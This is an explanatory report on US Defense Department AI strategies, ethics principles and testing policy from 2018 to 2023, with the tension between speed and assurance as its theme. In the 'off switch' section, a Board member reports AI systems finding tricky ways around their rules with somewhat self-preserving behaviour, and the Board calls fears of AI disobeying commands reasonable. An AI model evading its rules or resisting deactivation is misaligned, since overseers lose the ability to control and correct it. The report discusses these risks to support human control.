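# Speed of adoption versus risk and assurance in US defense AI strategies

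## The documents, and why testing takes time

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Between 2018 and 2023, it published a series of strategies, principles and policies on artificial intelligence (AI), which it defines as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence." In them, the Department's leaders told the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, because China and Russia were investing heavily in it, but to field only systems that work reliably and lawfully. These goals conflict when gathering evidence that a system works takes longer than commanders want to wait. The Pentagon calls this evidence assurance, meaning results from testing and other analysis that justify relying on a system for a stated use.

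### Eight documents of unequal force

The series starts with the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), the public version of a classified plan for the whole military. Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis released it on January 19, 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Defense (2018) followed with a strategy for AI alone. That strategy dates from 2018, but its public summary came out in February 2019. The gap causes mistakes. For example, a Brookings Institution (2024) glossary of military AI terms dates the summary to February 2018. The series ends with the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), which superseded both the 2018 AI strategy and a 2020 data strategy. Five more documents fall in between.

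| Date | Document | Force inside the Department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2018 | National Defense Strategy (public summary) | Guides: sets priorities for forces and budgets |
| 2018; public summary February 2019 | AI strategy | Guides |
| February 2020 | AI ethical principles | Binds as policy (Secretary's memorandum), without test procedures |
| 2020 | Data strategy | Guides |
| May 2021 | Responsible AI memorandum | Binds as policy (Deputy Secretary's memorandum) |
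| June 2022 | Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway | Guides: a plan for applying the principles |
| January 2023 | Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems (first version 2012) | Binds |
| November 2023 | Data, analytics and AI adoption strategy | Guides, with a few assigned tasks |

A strategy sets goals but does not require a program manager, the official who runs a purchase, to carry out any particular test. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks called the 2023 strategy "a guide" in its foreword. Its deadline was administrative, giving each component of the Department (a military service, command or agency) 60 days to name an office responsible for carrying out the strategy.

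Programs that build weapons with autonomous functions have to follow Directive 3000.09. In its AI strategy, the Department of Defense listed "realistic and rigorous testing" among the 2012 version's requirements, along with training for commanders and operators.

The two memoranda are harder to classify. They are orders from the top of the Department, but testers need a more detailed rule before they can fail a system under a principle as broad as "reliable." The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) introduced one such rule nearly five years after the principles. It requires testers who judge whether an AI system is effective and suitable to also evaluate it against the five ethical principles.

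Most test requirements are in manuals of this kind and the instructions above them. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity and software, instructions and manuals cover what the Department requires, and guidebooks cover how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is therefore guidance, not a set of requirements. The same is true of a September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, which still listed Directive 3000.09 and the 2023 adoption strategy among the Department's policies (Department of Defense, 2025). The rules also keep changing, and *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported another new manual in March 2026.

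### Where "the speed of relevance" comes from

"The speed of relevance" is the Pentagon's phrase for delivering a capability soon enough to matter against a rival. In September 2017, Mattis told an Air Force audience that forces failing to adapt at that speed would lose advantages they had held since World War II, according to the Department of Defense's news report *Mattis* (2017). Four months later, the phrase appeared in a heading of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, "Deliver performance at the speed of relevance."

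The argument under that heading is about procurement in general and does not mention AI. It starts from the idea that success no longer goes to the country that invents a technology first, but to the one that "better integrates it and adapts its way of fighting." By that standard, the Department was spending too long perfecting its equipment while troops waited. It was "over-optimized for exceptional performance," and its bureaucracy was "centered on exacting thoroughness and minimizing risk above all else." The proposed remedy was faster delivery with frequent modular upgrades, and an end to "cumbersome approval chains" and "overly risk-averse thinking."

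The Department of Defense's *National Defense Strategy* applies the same reasoning to software on its last page, where it says engineers should design for "routine replacement instead of static configurations that last more than a decade." It also says programs should build prototypes before they fix their requirements. That makes sense for a buyer who does not yet know what is possible, but early on, testers have no settled requirement to test against.

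*Remarks by Secretary Mattis on the National Defense Strategy*, delivered at the launch, makes the same complaint about processes "insufficiently responsive to the department's needs for new equipment." These passages do not single out testing as a cause of delay. But test results feed into the approval chains that the strategy calls cumbersome, so an official could read the passages as a reason either to test earlier and more often or to test less.

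The phrase "speed of relevance" does not appear in the public summary of the 2018 AI strategy, but the reasoning behind it does. The Department of Defense opened its strategic approach there with a line from the National Defense Strategy in favor of "experimentation and calculated risk-taking." The 2023 adoption strategy uses the phrase twice. On page 4, the Department promises to seize advances in technology "at the speed of relevance and at the scale of our global mission." On page 12, in a passage about contracting, it wants solutions "delivered responsibly at the speed of relevance." Later sections cover the content of both strategies, while this one covers the approval process that fast adoption has to go through.

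### How a system normally wins approval

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, described the standard route to deployment in a long document supporting its *AI Principles*. The board called the process well established, "even if byzantine in application." Officials identify a need and compare ways of meeting it. A program then reduces the technical risk, often with competing prototypes, before engineers build and test the full design. Some units receive the system in limited numbers, and after realistic trials an official decides whether to produce or deploy it at full scale. Formal reviews called milestones separate the main phases. Weapons also need a legal review to check that they are consistent with the law of war.

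Developmental testing runs through the engineering phases. The developers and the program office check whether the product meets its specification, part by part and then as a whole. These tests should reveal faults, such as a radar that falls short of its stated range or a program that crashes on a malformed message, while redesign is still affordable. For the largest programs, the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the plan for this testing.

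Operational testing comes later and checks whether ordinary troops can do their job with the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires that trained operators use a version representative of what units will receive, under conditions that include extreme weather and the threats the system is likely to face. The older *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* extended the cybersecurity part of the test to network administrators and the help desk. A system that meets its full specification can still fail operational testing, for example because its alarms go off so often that crews switch them off, or because it works well only until an enemy jams the data link. A related program, live fire testing, assesses how well a system survives attack and how much damage a weapon does.

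The services' own operational test agencies run these trials. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sits above them, with duties set by federal law. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the office as the Secretary's "senior advisor" on operational and live fire testing. DOT&E picks the programs that need its oversight, reviews their tests and reports on them independently. This independence matters because program managers answer for cost and schedule, and contractors want to deliver, so both have reasons to interpret an ambiguous result favorably. DOT&E can tell the Secretary that a trial was too easy, or that a system passed only because the testers left out the hard cases.

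Software also needs a separate security approval before it connects to a live network, often before the operational test. An official responsible for the network's security examines the evidence about the system's protections and signs an authorization to operate, which accepts whatever risk remains. This review catches unpatched components, weak access controls and connections an intruder could use. It does not assess accuracy, so an image-recognition program can hold a valid authorization and still misidentify trucks. Under a newer arrangement, continuous authorization to operate, officials monitor the protections all the time, so each new release does not need its own full review. In the 2023 strategy, the Department planned to automate steps of this kind.

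The trials are only part of the delay. The 2024 instruction requires planners to allow time and money to correct the faults that testing finds, and to verify the corrections before the program moves on. A serious fault can require more than one round of correction and verification. The instruction also applies to the faster purchasing routes the Department has created, including one for software and one for urgent needs, and calls for the amount of testing to match the risk. A faster route therefore changes how much operational testing a program does and when, but doesn't remove the basic obligation to test.

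### Why machine learning strains the process

Most of the AI in these documents is machine learning. The Brookings Institution defines machine learning algorithms as ones that "build a model based on training data," often without anyone explicitly programming the task. Suppose the Army wants software that finds military trucks in aerial photographs. Developers collect thousands of desert images, label the ones with trucks, and train a neural network, which is a program with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those numbers until the program's answers match the labels. The program does very well on desert photographs that the developers held back from training, but the Army then uses it in a forest.

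The network may now miss most of the trucks. In the desert, a dark rectangle with a sharp shadow on pale ground was a good sign of a truck, and the network may have come to depend on those features. Tree cover breaks up the outline and hides the shadow. Engineers call this mismatch between training conditions and conditions of use distributional shift. Nothing in the software has broken, and it may report wrong answers with as much confidence as right ones.

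The usual process has trouble with this case at every stage, beginning with the specification. An engineer can specify that a fuse must arm a set number of seconds after launch, and a tester can time it. The developers turned to machine learning here because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a truck. They can specify a success rate, but it means something only for a stated range of conditions. The Defense Innovation Board warned that for some learning systems, defining this range, the "domain of use," can be "incredibly difficult."

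Reading the code does not help much either, because AI systems, according to the Department of Defense's 2024 manual, "derive their logic from patterns and features within training data." The same data can produce a different model each time the developers run the training, so approving the training method does not replace testing each resulting model. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that assessed the Pentagon's AI testing for the Board in 2019, noted that a modern network has millions of parameters, which only an expert can examine in any depth when the network makes a mistake. Military test teams will usually know less about the model than the people who built it.

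Ordinary software is also too complex to test exhaustively, so the difficulty of testing machine learning is partly an old problem made worse. But a programmer who finds a bug in conventional code can usually trace it to particular lines and work out what else the repair will affect. A network that misses trucks under trees has no faulty line to fix, so its developers collect forest images and retrain it, which changes many of its parameters at once.

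Retraining the network produces a new model, which may have become worse in the desert while it improved in the forest. The only way to find out is to repeat the old tests along with the new ones. If the developers release an update every month and a test campaign takes six months, the troops are always using a version that nobody has fully tested. The 2024 manual therefore says that testing "must keep pace with the development cadence of the AI model" and continue after the system enters service. Commercial firms often solve this problem by trying out new models on customers, but MITRE thought that doing the same with soldiers would expose them to unnecessary risk.

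Better test data can catch part of the forest problem before anyone deploys the software. The manual calls for an independent test set that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. A tester could add woodland photographs, but would first have to think of woodland. Five kinds of terrain, four seasons, four times of day and five types of camouflage already make 400 combinations, before any enemy tries to fool the network. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI components. The Board thought that adequate testing "may in fact be impossible" when several AI systems use one another's outputs.

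How much assurance a system needs depends on its use. The Board suggested that where no one's life, well-being or property is at risk, "perhaps less or even no assurance is required," and that a mission with lives at stake calls for much more. A mechanic will notice mistakes made by software that predicts when a truck needs new brakes. There is much less room for error when software picks out trucks for attack, and an enemy has the most reason to deceive software of that kind.

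The binding rules so far cover only part of the technology. The manual, as issued in December 2024, concentrates on supervised learning, the method in the truck example, in which people label the training data. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which includes chatbots. The Department put those off until test procedures for them "mature."

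## The 2018 AI strategy: faster adoption with a safety pillar

The Pentagon wrote its first AI strategy six years before it issued the 2024 test manual. FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan approved the strategy in June 2018. The full text is classified, but the Department released a 17-page public summary in February 2019. According to the first sentence of the summary's preface, the strategy "directs the DoD to accelerate the adoption of AI."

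The summary has five lines of effort. Four are about getting AI into use: delivering systems for important missions, building shared data and tools, training and hiring staff, and working with companies, universities and allies. The fifth is "Leading in military ethics and AI safety."

### The case for speed

The Department of Defense opened its argument by warning that China and Russia "are making significant investments in AI for military purposes" and that these "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages." The summary has no figures to support this. A month later, Michael Brown, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave some to a Senate subcommittee. His written statement, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-502*, cited Chinese targets for a domestic AI market of $22.3 billion by 2020 and $59.6 billion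 by 2025. Chinese local governments had also pledged more than $7 billion. These sums cover AI in general, so they are better evidence of China's commitment to the technology than of what its army could do with it. Brown also put Russia behind both China and the United States in investment, research and startups.

The Department wrote that "the costs of not implementing this strategy are clear" and named four. Without AI, the armed forces would be left with old systems "irrelevant to the defense of our people." Alliances would lose cohesion, the country would lose access to markets and become less prosperous, and free societies would face "growing challenges." The military consequence is the easiest to believe, since equipment without AI could plausibly lose to equipment with it. The economic consequence is less direct. The Department stated in the preface that a strong military preserves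 access to markets, but it never explained how much of that access depends on AI.

The summary also argues for adoption on the grounds that AI would make existing work cheaper and safer. Software might warn a pilot of a hidden danger, or predict which part of an aircraft will fail next. Brown's early results for aircraft maintenance indicated a potential 28 percent drop in unscheduled work across six subsystems of the E-3, a radar plane, and more than 32 percent across ten subsystems of the C-5, a large transport. If those results hold up, delaying adoption keeps aircraft on the ground that could be flying.

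The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's central AI office from 2018 to 2022, was responsible for producing such results. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended such an office in October 2016, and Patrick Shanahan created it with a memorandum on June 27, 2018, according to GovAI's *JAIC* (2018). In the summary, the Department gave the JAIC "an emphasis on near-term execution and AI adoption." Other organizations, such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), kept the longer-term research. The JAIC's budget grew from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $278.2 million in fiscal 2021, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

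The Department also promised a culture that "welcomes and rewards appropriate risk-taking," in which people learn by "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale." A team that tries ten cheap prototypes and drops eight has lost little, and has probably learned more than a team that spent the same money on one. But this approach is safe only if the failures are small in their consequences as well as their budgets.

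The JAIC's first projects met that condition fairly well. One predicted faults in H-60 helicopters, and another helped emergency crews respond to wildfires and hurricanes. FedScoop's *Military's AI hub is ready to think about war* later described this early work as "lower-risk and more public-friendly." The strategy summary does not explain how a weapons project could fail on a small scale. The JAIC would soon face that question, because its biggest priority for fiscal 2020 was "AI for maneuver and fires," meaning the movement of forces and the use of firepower. C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon’s AI center is poised for a breakthrough* listed target development and autonomous and swarming systems among the planned work.

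The Department also said the JAIC would give priority to "dissolving the traditional sharp division between research and operations." It said new technology changes how people work and brings "new forms of brittleness and error," which researchers need to hear about from users. A brittle system, like the truck detector in the forest, fails abruptly outside familiar conditions. That is a good reason to involve users early, but the old division gave independent testers a natural place to step in, after the laboratory had finished and before the troops depended on the product. The Department said pilot projects would use "standardized processes" for testing and evaluation, but it did not describe any.

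### Jack Shanahan's argument

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director (not the deputy secretary of the same surname), argued for urgency more fully than the summary does. He had spent two years running Project Maven, which used AI to help analysts review surveillance video. At a Pentagon briefing in August 2019, he said China had an "advantage over the US in speed of adoption and data," Business Insider reported.

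Shanahan's explanation had more to do with institutions than with algorithms. China's armed forces could adopt commercial technology quickly because the state had tied civilian and military work together. Google had just given up its part in the Pentagon's Maven project after employees protested. Unless the government repaired its relations with industry and universities, he said, it ran "the real risk of not moving as fast as China." He did not think the United States was behind on everything. China had huge amounts of data on its own society, but that was a "different kind of data than full-motion video from Afghanistan and Iraq." The American military had data that was more useful for war, but it could waste that advantage by being slow to use it.

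In a keynote that FedScoop reported, Shanahan also described the danger of falling behind. He imagined the eve of a major conflict with a peer competitor 20 years in the future. A fully AI-enabled American force would have no guarantee of winning, he said, but without one "we will incur an unacceptably high risk of losing." On this view, failing to adopt AI that proves decisive is a much worse mistake than adopting AI that proves of little use, because the first could lose a war and the second wastes money. VentureBeat's *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech* reported that he expected future combat to shock people with its speed and chaos. If events move faster than people can decide, commanders will have to rely on software to some extent, and they will have to learn to do so before the fighting starts.

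Time also matters because Maven used operators' feedback to improve its algorithms. Shanahan told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that the first version of an algorithm was meant to let an operator complain that it wasn't good enough and describe what would be better, not to change much itself. "Absent somebody getting to play with AI, it's science fiction," he said. So a month's delay in fielding also delays feedback by a month and pushes back every later version. Shanahan doubted that he would "ever be entirely satisfied that we're moving fast enough," C4ISRNET reported.

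Officials even presented near-term use as good for safety. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s First AI Strategy Will Focus on Near-Term Operations — and Safety* quotes one who said, shortly before the summary came out, that once AI affects real operations, "you have to think more seriously about ethics and safety." The argument has some merit, because a commander with a real tool has to work out who will check its output and who answers for its mistakes, while a laboratory can put those questions off for years.

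Faster adoption still requires testing, and Shanahan treated it that way. He told the senators that Maven had never fielded an algorithm without a "rigorous and disciplined" test process, "as brittle as those algorithms are." At the same hearing, DARPA's Peter Highnam said one of the agency's main concerns was deploying technology "when we don't fully understand its failure modes."

Still, a 20-year horizon is a good reason to start collecting data and hiring engineers now, but a much weaker reason to field a particular system in March if its testers want until September. The warning about losing also depends on the AI working. A force that relies on AI software might end up worse off than it would have been without it if the software fails in unfamiliar terrain.

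### The safety pillar, action by action

Under the fifth pillar, the Department of Defense committed itself to "both near- and long-term AI safety" and set out six actions.

The first action listed was to develop ethical principles in consultation with experts from universities, companies and other countries. The Department cited its 2012 weapons directive as an example of existing guidance. On the day the summary came out, the Defense Innovation Board was still drafting the principles, which FedScoop called the biggest missing piece. "We do not have time to waste," Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told reporters. He thought the Department could set up the JAIC, its shared AI office, while the board worked on the principles. Shanahan said of the board's work, "It doesn't stop us from going forward." That was reasonable for cloud storage and data tools, which can be built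 before questions of accountability are settled, but the JAIC was also launching its first projects at the time.

Some outside experts doubted that principles would be enough. Defense One quoted ethicists affiliated with New York University's AI Now Institute, who had written that ethical codes help only when they are built into developers' processes and "backed by enforceable mechanisms of responsibility." The summary contains no such mechanism for the principles it promised.

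The Department also said it would fund research on AI systems that have "a lower risk of accidents," resist hacking and "adversarial spoofing" (inputs an enemy designs to fool the system), show "less unexpected behavior," and minimize bias. It would also consider "emergent effects," which arise when two or more systems interact. For example, one program might spot a possible enemy vehicle and report it with low confidence. A second program, which plans routes, treats the report as confirmed and diverts a convoy. The first program then flags the convoy's unusual movement as further evidence of enemy activity. Each program could have passed its own tests, because the fault is in the connection between them. Testing these connections is a lot of work, because ten systems form 45 possible pairs, plus larger groups. The passage on emergent effects is one of the more technically perceptive in the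 summary, although the Department promised only to "consider" the problem.

The same action included a promise to "pioneer and share novel approaches to testing, evaluation, verification, and validation." Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that it serves its intended use. The promise implies that the Department found its existing methods inadequate for AI. It was therefore planning to speed up fielding while still developing ways to test the systems it fielded, and the summary does not connect the two schedules. The summary calls cybersecurity "a precondition for secure uses of AI" but does not make good test results a precondition.

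The strategy also promised to keep funding "explainable AI," meaning systems that show users the basis for their outputs. DARPA was already running a research program on such systems. If a program that identifies trucks in images highlights the pixels behind its answer, an analyst may notice that it has been relying on a shadow instead of the truck. The Department hoped that explanations would help people "appropriately trust" AI, which would sometimes mean trusting it less. Explanations help with individual cases, but a commander still needs testing to learn how often the system is wrong.

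Two of the actions concerned other countries. The Department said it would be open about its research on AI ethics, reliability and security, "to reduce the chance of misperception, miscalculation, or accidents." If a navigation fault sends a drone across a border, the country on the other side may take it for an attack, but this is less likely if that country knows how such systems fail. The Department also wanted global guidelines for military AI, which it would promote partly through talks between armed forces.

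Both aims are in tension with the race against China. Shanahan told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon was doing everything it could to keep others from learning "how we built our algorithms." In a written answer, he supported work on international norms "while precluding unnecessary restrictions" on American development and fielding. The Pentagon could share safety methods and keep designs secret, but the summary gives no guidance on how to separate the two.

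The last action was to use AI to spare civilians, by giving commanders a better picture of who is near a target. Here, faster adoption could also improve safety. If software can help a crew notice a family in a building, delaying it leaves civilians at greater risk. But if the software wrongly shows the building as empty, it makes the strike more dangerous, because the crew has a reason to stop looking. Only testing can show which happens more often. The Department wrote in the summary that AI "can reduce the risk of civilian casualties," but cited no evidence that any system had done so.

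### When the goals conflict

The summary devotes a paragraph to confidently describing the consequences of delay. It has no similar paragraph on what could happen if adoption goes wrong, such as a strike on the wrong target or troops who stop using good software because an earlier version misled them. The Department was aware of such dangers, as its references to accidents and brittleness show, but it treated them as subjects for research and never as possible reasons to wait.

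If imagery software has met its developers' accuracy target but operational testers want four more months to try it in snow, both the program manager and the testers could quote the summary to support their positions. The manager could cite its language on "near-term execution" and risk-taking to argue for going ahead, while the testers could cite "robust, reliable" systems to argue for waiting. The summary doesn't set a test threshold, such as a maximum error rate, that would settle the argument. It also doesn't rank the two goals or identify an official who could stop the fielding.

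The JAIC was the obvious candidate for that role, but the Department gave it a different one. Its task list starts with delivering AI rapidly and includes a duty to "facilitate" policy on ethics and safety. FedScoop reported that the JAIC would have to vet any AI project costing more than $15 million. A month later, Shanahan wrote to the U.S. Senate subcommittee that the JAIC would only coordinate projects above $15 million a year, and would not control how the services carried them out or paid for them. He wrote that even this coordination was "not fully in place yet."

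Senator Mazie Hirono asked who in the Department was responsible for the ethical use of AI. Shanahan replied that the responsibility "will be widely shared across the Department," among developers, trainers, leaders and users. Sharing it makes some sense, since a developer and a commander will catch different mistakes, but it also means that no one person has the job of refusing unethical uses.

Defenders of the strategy can reasonably reply to much of this that the public summary of a longer document is not a rulebook. One test threshold could not suit both a wildfire map and a targeting aid. Officials could also stop a bad system through procurement milestones, operational testing, legal reviews of weapons and the 2012 directive, none of which the strategy cancelled.

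The reply is more convincing about thresholds than about priorities. A strategy is largely meant to choose among goals, and the Department did so on other matters. It put near-term use ahead of long-term research in the JAIC's work and said it would prioritize AI that assists people with tedious tasks. It could have added a sentence on what should happen when a deadline conflicts with a test plan.

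That leaves the possibility that the missing material was in the classified text. Congress's auditors had access to both versions.

### What the auditors found

In its March 2022 report, GAO assessed the classified strategy and the public summary as a single document against ten characteristics of a comprehensive strategy, including performance measures, resources and the handling of risk. The strategy fully included a mission statement, goals, ethical values and workforce, and partly included the other six characteristics. GAO found that the strategy "lists AI-related risks" but that "risk mitigation and risk response are not included." It also found that the strategy discussed resources in general terms but did not specify the types of staff, technology or contracts needed.

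The full mark for ethical values and the partial mark for risk are compatible. GAO gave the full mark because the strategy made ethics and safety one of its strategic areas, while the risk criterion required the Department to analyze what could go wrong and plan a response. GAO's idea of risk covered anything that might keep the Department from reaching its objectives, so a failure to hire enough engineers would count as well as a faulty targeting system. The finding therefore shows that the missing risk plan was not in the classified text, but not how carefully the Department had thought about accidents.

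GAO also reviewed nine related plans, including the AI strategies of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. None fully described either risk or resources. Four described risk in part and five omitted it, while five described resources in part and four omitted them.

Officials gave the auditors various explanations. A JAIC official said that resources had not been settled when the strategy came out, but could not say why it lacked more on risk; the chief information officer's staff had written it before the JAIC took it over. An Army official said that performance measures belong in an order that carries out a strategy. A Navy official said that the service had not fielded enough AI to have the data it needed to determine risk. That was probably true, but one purpose of testing is to learn about some of the risk before fielding. GAO's own explanation was that the Pentagon had never told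 the people writing these plans to cover risk or resources.

GAO therefore recommended that the deputy secretary issue guidance requiring future AI strategies to include all ten characteristics. The deputy secretary was also to consider the practices in GAO's 2021 AI accountability framework for federal agencies when preparing the guidance. The Pentagon agreed with this and six other recommendations. GAO now lists the recommendation as closed and implemented, citing the November 2023 adoption strategy and the guidance for carrying it out. GAO said the new strategy included the framework's four principles (data, governance, performance and monitoring), "which overlap with the characteristics of a comprehensive strategy."

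Overlap is a looser standard than the one GAO applied in 2022. In its closing note, GAO gave no new rating for risk or resources, and said the Pentagon was "better positioned" to include the key elements in future. The closure is therefore evidence that the Pentagon improved how it writes strategies, but not that it ever published the missing plan for AI failures.

One of the seven recommendations is still open because the Pentagon has not finished defining who is responsible for what when its components work together on AI. In August 2026, officials told GAO they expected to finish by April 2027, eight years after Shanahan told Senator Hirono that responsibility would be widely shared.

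## The 2020 ethical principles and data strategy

The Pentagon took another year to produce the ethical principles it had promised in its AI strategy. The Defense Innovation Board approved five principles in October 2019, and Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted a reworded version in February 2020. Both versions use the same headings: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Board also suggested how to decide which AI systems the Department could adopt quickly and which needed more scrutiny first, a question the strategy had left open.

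### How the Board wrote its principles

The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board for the principles in July 2018, after about 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition against their company's work on Project Maven. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), the military needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared that more would refuse to work on its projects. The Board's chair, Eric Schmidt, had been executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Board listed building trust in military AI, inside the Defense Department and among the public, as one of its reasons for the project. The principles were therefore partly an aid to adoption from the start.

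The study took 15 months. The Board held closed discussions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It also held public sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but a government shutdown forced it to cancel the one at Harvard. It drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. Participants included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, and retired general John Allen. The Board also heard from an adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross and an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. The Board noted that participants did not necessarily endorse the result.

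The Defense Innovation Board then tested the draft principles in a "red team" session, in which participants look for weak points, and a table-top exercise, in which they talk through a scenario. The aim was to see how the principles held up in realistic policy decisions and against current intelligence on military uses of AI. In another session, more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" the draft. Sessions like these can reveal that a principle is ambiguous or unworkable, but these sessions did not test any AI system. Outsiders can't tell what changed as a result of the red team session, because it was classified.

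### An argument about the off switch

The Defense Innovation Board met to vote on October 31, 2019. It had cut 25 draft principles to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*. Most of the debate was about the last, "governable." The Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that deliberations "swirled around the 'off switch question.'"

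The draft in GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* called for AI systems able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior." It did not specify who or what would do this. It could mean that an AI system should switch itself off, which would be of little help if the system's own decision-making had failed.

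Danny Hillis, a computer designer on the Board, said the AI systems he had built were good at finding "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them." Some of this behavior was "kind of self-preserving," he said, and could drift from what the designer intended. He wanted a reliable off switch that either a person or an automatic mechanism could trigger. Milo Medin of Google said engineers could build one much as they do for ordinary computer systems, by having separate hardware supervise the software. On a drone, for example, a simple independent circuit could force a landing whenever the aircraft left its permitted area, whatever the navigation software had calculated.

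Klare reports that some members thought the draft left too much to chance, so the Board amended it to call for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation." The Board then approved the principles unanimously.

The Defense Innovation Board stopped short of requiring that people be able to disable every AI system completely at any moment. In a footnote to its supporting document, the Board noted that the military already uses weapons without AI that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point." An artillery shell is one example. The Board wrote that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the Department, but that "concerns over AI systems learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable." It presented the principle as a compromise between these two concerns.

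Stopping a system can also be dangerous. If missile-defense software shuts down during an attack because the incoming missiles look unfamiliar, the people it was protecting may die. The Board advised that a system should detect when it has left its intended domain of use and then, depending on the system, either ask a human operator for guidance or halt.

### What changed when the Pentagon adopted them

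Esper adopted the principles on February 24, 2020. The Department of Defense's press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the official wording and quotes Esper as saying that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI." Jack Shanahan of the JAIC connected ethical principles with faster adoption at a briefing that day. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) reports that he again tied victory in future wars to AI and said that the nation that successfully put AI principles into practice would lead in the technology for many years.

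The two principles that matter most for testing and control changed as follows.

| Point | Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | Department of Defense, February 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable: what developers must define | "an explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Reliable: what testing covers | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
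| Reliable: the duty to test | "should be tested and assured" | "will be subject to testing and assurance" |
| Governable: what to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Governable: how to stop a system | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
| Governable: when to stop it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

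For the truck detector, a domain of use might be clear daytime photographs of desert, while a "use" can be just finding trucks. A careful tester could still insist that a well-defined use includes terrain and weather, but the adopted text provides less support for that.

Effectiveness replaced robustness on the list of qualities to test. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when inputs are unusual, degraded or hostile. Testing for effectiveness is useful because a system can withstand interference and still be no use to the troops. But a detector could find 95 percent of the trucks in a trial and miss nearly all of those under camouflage netting. A tester checking robustness would report the results for those trucks separately, but one checking effectiveness might report only the average. A good operational test would include camouflage anyway, so the change probably matters most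 for software that never gets such a test.

The Department changed "should" to "will," as is normal when advice becomes policy. But its phrase "subject to testing" is slightly looser than the original "tested," and neither version requires a system to pass its tests before anyone uses it.

Without "human or automated," the adopted sentence on governability is close to the draft that some Board members had found too weak. The Department still has to build in some means of stopping a misbehaving system. Shanahan said "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. Either a manual switch or an automatic cut-off would satisfy the adopted text, and either would have satisfied the Board's version, because it said "or." The deletion therefore removed a reminder to consider both kinds of switch, not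 a guarantee of human control. That could matter for fast systems, because a person is too slow to stop software that can do its damage in half a second.

Deleting "escalatory" does not narrow the principle either, since "unintended behavior" already covers escalation. Suppose a program that defends a network responds to an intrusion by attacking the computers it came from. If nobody intended that response, both versions apply, but the Defense Innovation Board's wording would have prompted reviewers to ask whether the program could make a crisis worse. The Board also warned of a "flash war." For systems with a foreseeable risk of escalation, it suggested limits on the force they could use, separation between AI cyber systems, and several layers of authorization. It compared these safeguards to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices hit a preset threshold.

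"Unintended consequences" is broader than "unintended harm or disruption." It covers more than any system could detect, so testers have to decide which consequences count.

The Department also changed the remaining principles. The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development, deployment and use. The Department dropped outcomes and added a duty to use AI with "care." That makes it a little easier to argue that nobody is responsible for a bad result if everyone followed the procedure. The Board wanted the Department to "avoid" bias, but the Department promised to "minimize" it and left out the Board's reference to harm to persons. The Department broadened the traceability principle by expecting "relevant personnel" to understand an AI system, which can include commanders and operators, while the Board had mentioned only "technical experts."

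Shanahan attributed most of the differences to lawyers making the language appropriate for the Department, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). He said the final version kept the Board's intent. His explanation is plausible for most of the edits, but it is too general to show why any particular word was removed.

Critics objected to wording that both versions share. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had taken part in the Board's expert discussions, said in the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project." She cited the requirement that people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment," because "appropriate" is "open to a lot of interpretations."

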